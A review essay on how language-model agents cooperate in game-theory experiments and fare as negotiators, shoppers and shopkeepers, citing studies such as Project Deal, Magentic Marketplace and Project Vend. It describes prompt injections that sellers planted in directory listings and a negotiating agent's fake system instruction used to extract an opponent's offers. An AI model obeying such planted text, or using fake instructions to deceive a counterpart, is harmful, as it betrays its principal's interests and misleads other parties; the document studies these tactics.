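Models could also have learned to cooperate from their pretraining text. Writing about the prisoner's dilemma contains both praise for cooperation and proofs that a rational player defects, so a model that imitates it might cooperate or defect, depending on the prompt.

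In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), four tuned open models played 50-round matches against copies of themselves under the standard payoffs, answering with only the name of a move. Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B cooperated in about 2% of rounds. When the researchers renamed "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square", the three larger models cooperated in only 36 to 52% of rounds.

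The small model changed in the opposite direction. When the prompt no longer named the game but kept the two words and the payoffs, its cooperation rose from 2% to 51% on average, with large differences between runs. It had apparently been defecting because it recognised the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is the textbook answer.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tracked which move Llama-3-8B favoured after each of its 32 layers. It leaned towards defecting through the first 24 layers, then shifted to about 95% for cooperation, before the last layer cut that to 39%. The late shift towards cooperation was present in the base model, and tuning only changed its strength. If that holds for other models, preference training did not create the cooperative lean. The evidence from larger models is weaker. The paper argues that the size of the last-layer cut matches how cooperatively each model plays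 when it reasons step by step. But Llama-3-70B, which had the strongest final lean towards cooperation of the three models examined, defected in almost every round when it reasoned first.

The three large models' cooperation also turned out to be conditional. Against Llama-3-8B, a defector, each cooperated in at most about 6% of rounds on average, so they were cooperative by default but hardly forgiving.

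Wording can't explain all of the cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Anthropic's larger models still cooperated about 70% of the time when the moves had random letters for names. But neutral names don't remove the influence of language. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese, with the moves called Option A and Option B, and reports that the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

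*M-CARE* (2026) argues that preference training is not the only source of cooperation, because Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B cooperated in every round while Llama 3.1 8B cooperated in 71%. This evidence is weak and indirect, since each model played ten matches and the study included no base versions. The paper recommends comparing base and tuned models.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on how well they predicted more than 10,000 human decisions. Base models predicted people better in games with many rounds, by nearly ten to one. Tuned models did better on one-shot textbook games and on the first round of longer ones. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning pulls models towards textbook behaviour and away from the reciprocity and retaliation that shape human play. A model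 that understands retaliation poorly might be easy to cheat, but predicting people's choices is a different task from playing the game.

Research on sycophancy, a chat model's tendency to agree with its user, offers only an analogy for generosity toward a counterpart. Rewarding user approval could plausibly produce sycophancy, but in a game or negotiation the counterpart is not the user, and pleasing the user is a reason to bargain hard. The analogy is stronger when the counterpart writes messages to the model, because they may look much like a user's.

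### Changes between developers and generations

Preference training does not appear to make models reliably generous. The 25 models in *Large language models converge* ranged from 1.5% cooperation (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) across ten games of cooperation. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, generation or ability to reason. The paper suggests that Anthropic's method of training models against written principles may instil cooperation more consistently, but developers also differ in their data, examples and later reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

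The trend over time depends on the developer too. Among OpenAI's "Mini" models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Google's "Flash" models rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3. (The paper warns that a firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. By its own figures, defection roughly doubled, from 50% to 94% of moves.)

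Comparisons between large and small models are less certain. The larger models, including GPT-5.4 at 48.4%, played only scripted opponents, once per condition, while the smaller ones also played one another, including GPT-5 Nano and other persistent defectors. This could explain part of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's small Haiku models and its larger ones.

A model's overall cooperation rate doesn't show whether an opponent can exploit it. The next table gives the probability that each model cooperates after its opponent cooperates and after its opponent defects. The last two columns show what an opponent would earn per round in a long match by always cooperating or always defecting, calculated from these probabilities and the standard payoffs.

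| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Always-cooperate earns | Always-defect earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 0.32 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |

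Claude Opus 4.6 is the most cooperative of these models, but a selfish opponent would still earn much more by always cooperating with it than by always defecting. Alternating between cooperation and defection would earn 2.42 points a round, which is also less than always cooperating. Llama 3.3 70B cooperates more often after a defection than after cooperation, so it rewards defection, although an opponent that always defected would still earn less than 2 points a round. The cooperation probabilities are pooled across several games and opponents, so a particular opponent could find weaknesses that don't show up in them.

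The last round of a match is a clearer weakness. Every player knew there would be ten rounds, yet Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last one, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar games. Some of Claude's last-round defections were probably retaliation against scripts that had been defecting, so it may cooperate even more often at the end with a partner that has behaved well. The paper calls this cooperation robust to endgame exploitation, but it protects only Claude's partner. A partner that waits until the last round to defect can still exploit Claude. Gemini 3 Pro played this way, cooperating more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten.

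### Models that free-ride

Some reasoning models have shown the opposite of generosity. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a 15-round public goods game. Each player received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. Players could also join a group whose members could spend tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Including the extra tokens provided for this, each player earned 52 a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. The prompt gave the rules and the history but no goal.

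| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share contributing 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
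| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The reasoning models, in the last five rows, contributed less than the others. But all of them came from OpenAI, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of OpenAI's other training choices. o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, so more reasoning didn't steadily reduce cooperation. At high effort, it earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed, probably in part because of the cost of punishments.

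Three of the four ordinary models gave rewards and almost no punishments, while the fourth, GPT-4o-mini, punished about once for every two rewards. People in the original human experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. These models had little to punish because none of their copies were free-riders, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat a free-rider.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that six recent models consistently defected when they played a social dilemma only once. The result held for large and small models, with and without reasoning. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, and the models had instructions to pursue their own payoff.

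The trust game is a harder test than the prisoner's dilemma. If the first player cooperates, it earns 10 when the second player shares the gains and nothing when it doesn't. Defecting earns it 4 or 6. Defecting is better only if the first player expects the second to be selfish, so a trusting model could easily have cooperated.

### Why the results disagree

The models in CoopEval defected every time, while in the 2026 tournaments, strategies that models wrote without instructions to be aggressive mostly cooperated. The number of rounds explains much of this difference. The CoopEval models played a single round, which left no chance to retaliate, while the tournament matches lasted 1,000 rounds, so a selfish model could produce both results. The CoopEval models also cooperated more when the researchers changed the rules to make cooperation advantageous.

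Older models cooperated when it made no sense, as GPT-4o-mini did in Payne and Alloui-Cros's shortest matches. Newer models' defection in CoopEval suggests that they mostly no longer do this, though the two studies used different prompts and payoffs.

The tournaments also tested how well models write a whole strategy, which is a different skill from choosing each move. A model writing a strategy can draw on well-known advice such as tit-for-tat and doesn't have to interpret a growing history before each move, so a good written strategy doesn't guarantee that the same model will play well move by move.

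The goal stated in the prompt also affects how generous models are. CoopEval gave its models selfish goals, while *Corrupted by Reasoning* gave none, so each model chose its own. The ordinary models mostly chose the group's welfare, and o1-mini mostly chose its own. Most models also contributed less in the collective-risk game when the prompt stated a selfish goal, which suggests that some apparent generosity is a guess about what the user wants. No study has varied the number of rounds, the form of the answer and the stated goal together for the same models, so we don't know how much each affects generosity.

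### Which models are too generous now

Of the models tested in 2026, Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick seem most likely to be too generous. Grok and Qwen kept paying into a shared pool after their payments could no longer change the outcome, and the Llama agents kept ordering the cheap dish while others ordered the expensive one at the Llama agents' expense. The prompt's wording may have contributed, since Qwen paid in much less when the prompt stated a selfish goal.

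Anthropic's larger models cooperate but retaliate quickly in the plain prisoner's dilemma. They are more vulnerable in the last round and in games disguised as stories, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies lost ground to its aggressive ones.

GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano are poor exploiters because they defect from the start, and a partner that retaliates leaves them with about 1 point a round. The more dangerous counterparts cooperate while it benefits them and defect when it is safe. Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round, and GPT-5.6 Luna cut its payments when it played with Grok agents, which paid enough to cover the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 was also an exploiter, earning about twice the cooperative payoff when it was alone among Llama agents. A model can be open to exploitation by one counterpart and exploit another. These findings apply only to the versions tested, because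 developers have since released successors to several of them, and cooperation has shifted by tens of points between past releases.

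## What does a weaker or softer agent cost the person it bargains for?

When two agents bargain over a price, every dollar one gives away comes from the person it acts for. An agent may give money away because it bargains badly or because it is too accommodating. A stronger model would help with the first fault, while the second calls for different instructions or training. Experiments that change only the model or only its manner give some idea of how much each fault costs.

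### Haggling with a budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025), a buyer agent and a seller agent haggle over real electronics, vehicles and houses. Both have the retail price, but only the seller has the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o estimated, and only the buyer has its budget. The buyer is told to get the lowest price it can and to refuse anything over budget. The seller tries to keep the price up and must refuse anything below cost. The buyer makes the first offer, and they take turns for up to 30 rounds.

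Each product had five possible buyer budgets. For a car with a retail price of $30,000 and a wholesale cost of $24,000, they would be $36,000, $30,000, $27,000, $24,000 and $19,200. The smallest budget is below the wholesale cost, so any deal breaks either the buyer's or the seller's instructions. Nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, played both buyer and seller, against each other and against copies of themselves.

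To measure the cost of using a weaker agent, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong bargainer and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models as the weak ones. They compared only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, so the table leaves out failed deals. The last column shows the change from the first row.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
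|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

A weak buyer cost its user 1 to 2%, and a weak seller cost its user 7 to 14%. The sellers' figures are lost revenue, and profit falls by a much larger percentage because the wholesale cost stays the same. For example, if a product's wholesale cost is 75% of its retail price, a seller that gives a 6% discount makes a profit of 19% of retail, while one that gives a 17% discount makes 8%. Over the whole experiment, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

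The choice of seller also mattered more than the choice of buyer elsewhere in the experiment. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 points, but when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the discounts it got from different sellers differed by 14.9 points. The public retail price is probably one reason. DeepSeek-R1 gave even a strong buyer only about 6% off, so a buyer that paid the retail price would lose little more than that, but a strong buyer can talk a weak seller down to its cost or below.

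### Deals that broke the user's limits

Weak models also broke the limits their users had set. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 0.4% to 4.8% for the other seven models. The same two models sold below cost most often, in 7.9% and 5.8% of cases. Buyers went over budget only when their budget was below the retail price, so this risk fell entirely on users with less to spend.

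When the user's budget was 20% above retail, several models paid more than the retail price. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the overpaying often began when the seller asked about the budget. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary, and the seller quoted a price close to it. The seller didn't need to lie, so this was poor bargaining rather than credulity.

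Buyers with large budgets also settled sooner. The average discount was nearly 9 points smaller at the largest budget than at the smallest, although the instructions always asked for the lowest possible price. Part of this gap is automatic, because a buyer that can afford only the wholesale cost must get a large discount or walk away, so nearly all its completed deals have large discounts.

More capable models rarely accept deals that lose them money. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate a supply contract. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both are instructed to refuse any contract that would lose them money.

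When they negotiated with copies of themselves, the three flagship models never accepted a loss-making contract, the three mid-tier models did so in 0.6% of negotiations, and the three cheapest or oldest did so in 19.2%. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B accounted for nearly all of the cases in this last group, accepting such contracts in 36.2% and 20.0% of their negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is in the same group but can reason before it answers, did so in 2.9%.

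In 109 of 138 such cases, a buyer agreed to pay more than the goods would bring in on average. A seller only has to compare the payment with its costs, but a buyer has to work out expected sales when demand is uncertain, which a weak model can easily get wrong. The models often described their strategy confidently while making these mistakes, so miscalculation seems a better explanation than kindness.

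### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' belongings for real money. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled on Slack, and closed deals without checking with the employees.

Four markets ran in parallel with the same people and the same items. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants exchanged items according to its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000. They learned which market was real, and that the models differed, only after they filled in a survey.

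Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item under different agents. From all 782 deals, the researchers estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was 12 or 13% of the average price of $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. In the real market, the average person sold about 2.7 items and bought as many, so someone represented by Haiku instead of Opus would lose about $14 to worse prices and also miss some deals.

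Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated $2.45 that an Opus buyer saves. The two averages cover different sets of items, so Haiku buyers may have bought more expensive ones. Alternatively, Haiku may have done especially badly against Opus. The $2.45 estimate is the safer measure of how much the buyer's model affects the price. Even that could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, because the agents chose their own deals.

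People did not seem to notice any of this. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the bundles of items they had bought and sold, 17 preferred the Opus market and 11 the Haiku one, a split that could easily be chance. The survey showed them the results of all four markets, so they could have compared prices. They may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

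### Was Haiku weaker or softer?

Haiku probably lost mainly because it was less capable. Anthropic makes both models and presumably trains them towards a similar character, and each person's instructions were the same in every market. The sales also suggest that Opus was better at setting opening prices and using competition between buyers. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

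If softness were the main cause, we might even expect Opus to have done worse, because Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 30 percentage points more often than its Haiku models in the comparison of 25 models across ten games. However, the larger models faced easier opponents.

The pattern is similar in other comparisons between models from the same developer. Zhu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger models got better prices as buyers and as sellers. In Liang and Xu's supply game, GPT-5.2 earned $931 per contract when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini earned $680, or 27% less. GPT-5.2 bargained slightly longer before settling, for 2.46 rounds on average instead of 2.03.

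Still, Project Deal can't rule out that Haiku was also more accommodating. A generous agent would keep overpaying even after learning the other side's limit, but the agents in the office market bargained without that information.

The employees' instructions made little detectable difference. Some asked their agents to be friendly, while others wanted them to start low and push hard. Sellers who asked for aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews. After accounting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect. Buyers who asked for aggressive agents paid $0.56 more than others, which was not significant either (p = 0.778).

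This is weak evidence that manner doesn't matter. Judging from the p-value, the true effect for buyers could plausibly be anywhere from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50. That range includes the $2.45 that an Opus buyer saved, so the experiment was too small to show that changing the instructions matters less than changing the model.

### Warm and dominant agents on the same model

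A larger study, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), varied the instructions and ran every agent on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. People wrote prompts for the negotiating agents in an international competition. In a round before the final, 254 agents negotiated the price of a table. In the final round, 197 agents each negotiated with every other agent in both roles, over a job contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair. The competition involved about 180,000 negotiations.

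GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (being friendly and showing empathy) and, separately, on dominance (pressing one's own interests firmly). A prompt can score high on both. One of the researchers also scored a fifth of the prompts, and those scores agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

In the furniture sales, an agent's gain is the difference between the agreed price and what it could get elsewhere, for example from a used-furniture store. A failed negotiation counts as zero. The next table compares a score of 20 with a score of 80 on one trait, holding the other trait at 50, using the study's regression coefficients. The figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

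| Sale and trait | Deal rate at 20 / 80 | Gain per completed deal at 20 / 80 | Average gain, failures included, at 20 / 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, warmth | 53% / 79% | $56 / $49 | $32 / $39 |
| Chair, warmth | 61% / 74% | $38 / $37 | $23 / $27 |
| Chair, dominance | 66% / 70% | $35 / $40 | $23 / $27 |

In the table sale, warmer agents gained less per deal but closed many more deals, so they gained more overall. Their gain per deal may be lower partly because they closed difficult deals that a colder agent would have lost. Dominance had no significant effect on gains in that sale. In the chair sale, warmth raised the deal rate without significantly lowering the gain per deal. Dominance raised the gain per deal without significantly changing the deal rate, and the two traits increased overall gains by about the same amount.

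An agent can therefore be both warm and firm. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about the competition, contrasts two of the agents. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness, and it gained little because other agents often walked away. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to get every bit of value it could. It did well both at closing deals and at gaining from them.

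The prompt for the competition's overall winner improved its bargaining by telling it to reason step by step before negotiating, assess both sides' priorities and decide when to walk away. The agent closed 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top both for its own gains and for the impression it made. It ran on the same small model as the other agents, so better preparation can make up for some lack of skill.

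Another prompt had its agent exploit the opponent's credulity. The agent sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the opponent to list its opening, middle and final offers and promising that the agent would not see the answer. It then held out for the terms the opponent had revealed. It was among the best agents at gaining value, though its opponents rated the experience poorly. Being politer or firmer would not have reduced an opponent's loss, because the opponent had revealed its own limit.

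Manner has a modest effect compared with everything else that affects a negotiation. Warmth and dominance together explained only about 0.2% of the variation in gains in the furniture negotiations. The study also didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. The averages are still clear because they cover tens of thousands of negotiations, compared with 782 deals in the office markets.

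### A capable model that sells cheaply

The evidence from Anthropic's office and from the two GPT models suggests that paying for a better model gets a better deal. Liang and Xu discuss Project Deal and argue that this advantage doesn't carry over to models from different developers. They paired the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with one another in 1,440 negotiations, all of which ended in agreement. The table gives the seller's share of the total profit. The results for models facing copies of themselves come from a separate part of the study.

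| Seller | Buyer: GPT-5.2 | Buyer: Gemini 3 Pro | Buyer: Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 46% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% | 46% | 39% |
| Qwen3-Max | 34% | 21% | 9% |

Qwen3-Max was the worst seller against every buyer. It kept 21% of the profit when selling to Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.2 kept 46% against the same buyer. The best possible contract in this game is worth about $1,560 to the two sides together, averaged over the two levels of demand. A firm selling to Gemini would therefore have made roughly $300 per contract through Qwen3-Max and about $700 through GPT-5.2.

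Qwen3-Max was also the best buyer against every seller. When it and Gemini bought from the same GPT-5.2 seller, Qwen got 59% of the profit and Gemini 54%. Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest model in the mixed pairings, and it does have the highest average share as a buyer, but that average includes games against the soft Qwen sellers, which Qwen itself faced only in self-play.

Qwen3-Max favours the buyer, whichever side it is on. A model that lacked bargaining ability should instead do badly in both roles, as GPT-5-mini did against GPT-5.2, and a model that was generous to its counterpart should also give too much away as a buyer. As a seller, Qwen3-Max mostly made passive offers that added a markup to its costs, so it may have learned that suppliers set prices this way, though the study doesn't identify the cause. The differences between developers persisted when the agents could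 exchange only numbers, so they don't depend on persuasive or friendly language.

Liang and Xu reject the idea that preference training made all the models favour buyers, because the three developers' models differ in whom they favour. They leave open the possibility that this variation comes from differences in training data, reward criteria or the guidelines given to human raters.

All nine models did share one kind of softness. The more patient agent got a smaller share of the profit than it would in the game's equilibrium, which the study used as its theoretical benchmark. In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy, and each draws correct inferences from the other's offers. The more patient party gets more of the profit because it loses less by waiting. The researchers told both agents how much each side's profit would shrink with every round of delay. When the seller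 was much more patient, the buyer got 40% of the profit, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 71%, compared with 91% in equilibrium.

The models moved towards an even split in both cases, which helps a principal in a weak position and hurts one in a strong position. Patience still affected the division more than anything else the researchers varied, explaining about 14% of the total variation in the buyer's share, compared with about 1% for the model's tier. Instructions can therefore matter a great deal when they change the terms of the bargain.

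### When a concession pays

Whether a softer agent costs its principal money depends on how likely the deal is to fail without the concession. In the table sale, moving from low to high warmth cut the gain per deal by about 13%. The deal rate had to rise from 53% to just over 60% to make up for this. It rose to 79%, so the warmer agent earned more per negotiation on average.

Qwen3-Max's concessions in the supply game won it no extra deals. Almost every negotiation succeeded, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro closed all of their cross-developer deals while keeping an average of 43% and 48% of the profit as sellers. The concessions didn't raise the two sides' combined profit either. When Qwen sold to GPT-5.2 or Gemini, the pair realised 92 to 94% of the possible profit, compared with over 98% when either of those models sold to Qwen.

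The consumer negotiations fell between these cases. GPT-3.5 and the small Qwen models closed more deals than average as sellers, but their margins were so thin that they earned less total profit than the stronger sellers. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per completed deal but closed too few deals to benefit. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 earned the most by doing reasonably well on both deal rate and profit per deal.

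The value of a deal also depends on the alternative. The gains in the furniture sales count a failed negotiation as zero, which is fair if the agent can go to the used-furniture store instead. If another buyer is about to offer more, closing quickly is a mistake, and markets with many sellers raise further problems. The other side's alternatives matter too. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if it is treated coldly. An agent that makes concessions to a counterpart with no other option is giving away its principal's money.

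## How do agents fare as buyers and shopkeepers when others try to manipulate them?

In a market with many sellers, a buyer's agent that haggles badly can still do well by comparing offers and taking the best one. To do this, it has to find suitable sellers, judge which claims to believe and wait for more than one offer, and a dishonest seller can interfere with each step. An agent running a shop deals with many customers, any of whom may ask for a discount or invent a reason to deserve one.

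### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which every customer and every business has its own agent. The customer's agent searches a directory of businesses and sends messages to ask about prices and features. A business agent can reply with a proposal that lists items and a price, which the customer's agent accepts by paying. At the start, customers' agents don't know what each business charges, and business agents don't know what customers are willing to pay.

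In the larger version, 100 customers chose among 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. A customer's score from a purchase is

utility = V × F − P,

where P is the price paid and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer wanted and 0 otherwise. V is the value of a satisfying purchase, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, then V is $40. Buying it for $18 at a restaurant with outdoor seating scores 22, while buying it for $18 at one without scores −18. Choosing the wrong restaurant therefore costs far more than missing a slightly better price. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores over all purchases.

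When agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, but those running on the commercial models still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items, regardless of its other features.

The agents did worse when they saw more search results. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, welfare in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. According to Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post about the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash messaged over a hundred businesses, but its welfare still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350. Sonnet 4 often messaged businesses that didn't sell what the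 customer wanted. Nobody was lying to the agents in this experiment, so these losses came from poor search.

### Fake awards and false instructions

Bansal and colleagues then tested what happens when a business lies in its directory description. Some lies were familiar from advertising aimed at people: invented awards, fake reviews, and warnings that nearby restaurants had contaminated food. Others were prompt injections, text that poses as instructions to the agent reading it. A basic version told agents to choose this business whatever else they found. A stronger one imitated an emergency alert and claimed that competitors were closed or under investigation. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments the dishonest business received.

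| Customer's model | Fake awards, reviews and warnings | Text posing as instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Resisted | Resisted |
| GPT-4.1 | Mostly resisted | Mostly resisted |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly resisted | Gave way in part to the stronger version, for restaurants |
| GPT-4o | Paid the dishonest business more | Often sent it every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Paid it more, especially for fake awards and reviews | Often sent it every payment |

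Microsoft's post credits Sonnet 4 with resisting every tactic, but the post's chart and the paper both show that it was Sonnet 4.5. A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, rarely managed to pay anybody, so its low payments to the dishonest business don't show whether it could resist manipulation.

An agent that pays more because of an invented award is credulous. Prompt injection also relies on credulity, but there the agent is wrong about the source of the text and treats a seller's words as an order from its own side. An agent needs some way to check an award to resist a fake one, but it could resist the basic injection by knowing that sellers have no authority to give it orders.

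The researchers wrote these tactics in advance, and the businesses couldn't adjust them after a failure. The small Qwen agent that learned to misstate the rules of rock, paper, scissors needed thousands of practice games to find a lie that worked. A seller with the same chance to practise might find one that works on Sonnet 4.5.

### The first offer usually wins

Every model that could complete purchases strongly preferred the first proposal it received. The table gives the rates Microsoft published for five of them.

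| Model | Chose first proposal | Chose second | Chose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The result least biased toward the first proposal came from GPT-4.1 when it hired contractors. It took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Bansal and colleagues put the usual advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. That range is rough because the published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 purchases per model in each market. With so few, one purchase more or less from the third business would change the ratio a great deal.

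Bansal and colleagues describe the agents' tendency to accept the first proposal as an advantage of speed over quality, but the experiment seems to have measured only speed. In a companion test of whether agents favour the business listed first, the three businesses were identical. If the proposals in the speed test were equally good too, accepting the first one saved time and did the customer no harm. The habit hurts customers only when a better offer would have come later. The falling welfare in the search experiment suggests that this does happen. Bansal and colleagues think that agents given long lists contact more unsuitable businesses, receive a poor proposal early and accept it.

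Without lying, a seller could exploit an agent's habit of taking the first offer by replying instantly with one that is only just acceptable. Sonnet 4.5 resisted every false claim in the manipulation experiment but still took the first offer 14 times out of 15, so making agents less credulous would not fix this habit.

### Claude's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gave a Claude agent human customers, many of whom enjoyed trying to trick it, whereas the Claude agents in the company's Project Deal traded only with one another. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company that partnered on the project, did the physical work. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered employees' requests on Slack.

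Employees talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes, and it let other customers use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point. It announced a plan to end the codes but was offering them again within days.

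This looks like generosity, since the agent kept giving after it learned what the gifts cost. But Claudius couldn't see the shop's whole history at once and relied on notes, so it may have lost track of its own decision. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests, but the experiment didn't test that.

Some of the other losses had nothing to do with kindness. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold $3 cans of Coke Zero beside a fridge where staff could take the same drink for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up their cost. The shop's steepest loss came from buying many cubes that it then priced below what it had paid.

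### New tools and an AI manager

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* post (December 2025) described a more successful shop, which had expanded to New York and London and had few loss-making weeks by the end. This time Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before placing an order. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes.

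Anthropic also added a second Claude agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. After it took over, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. One extra refund cancels out the savings from avoiding four 25% discounts on items of the same price. Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

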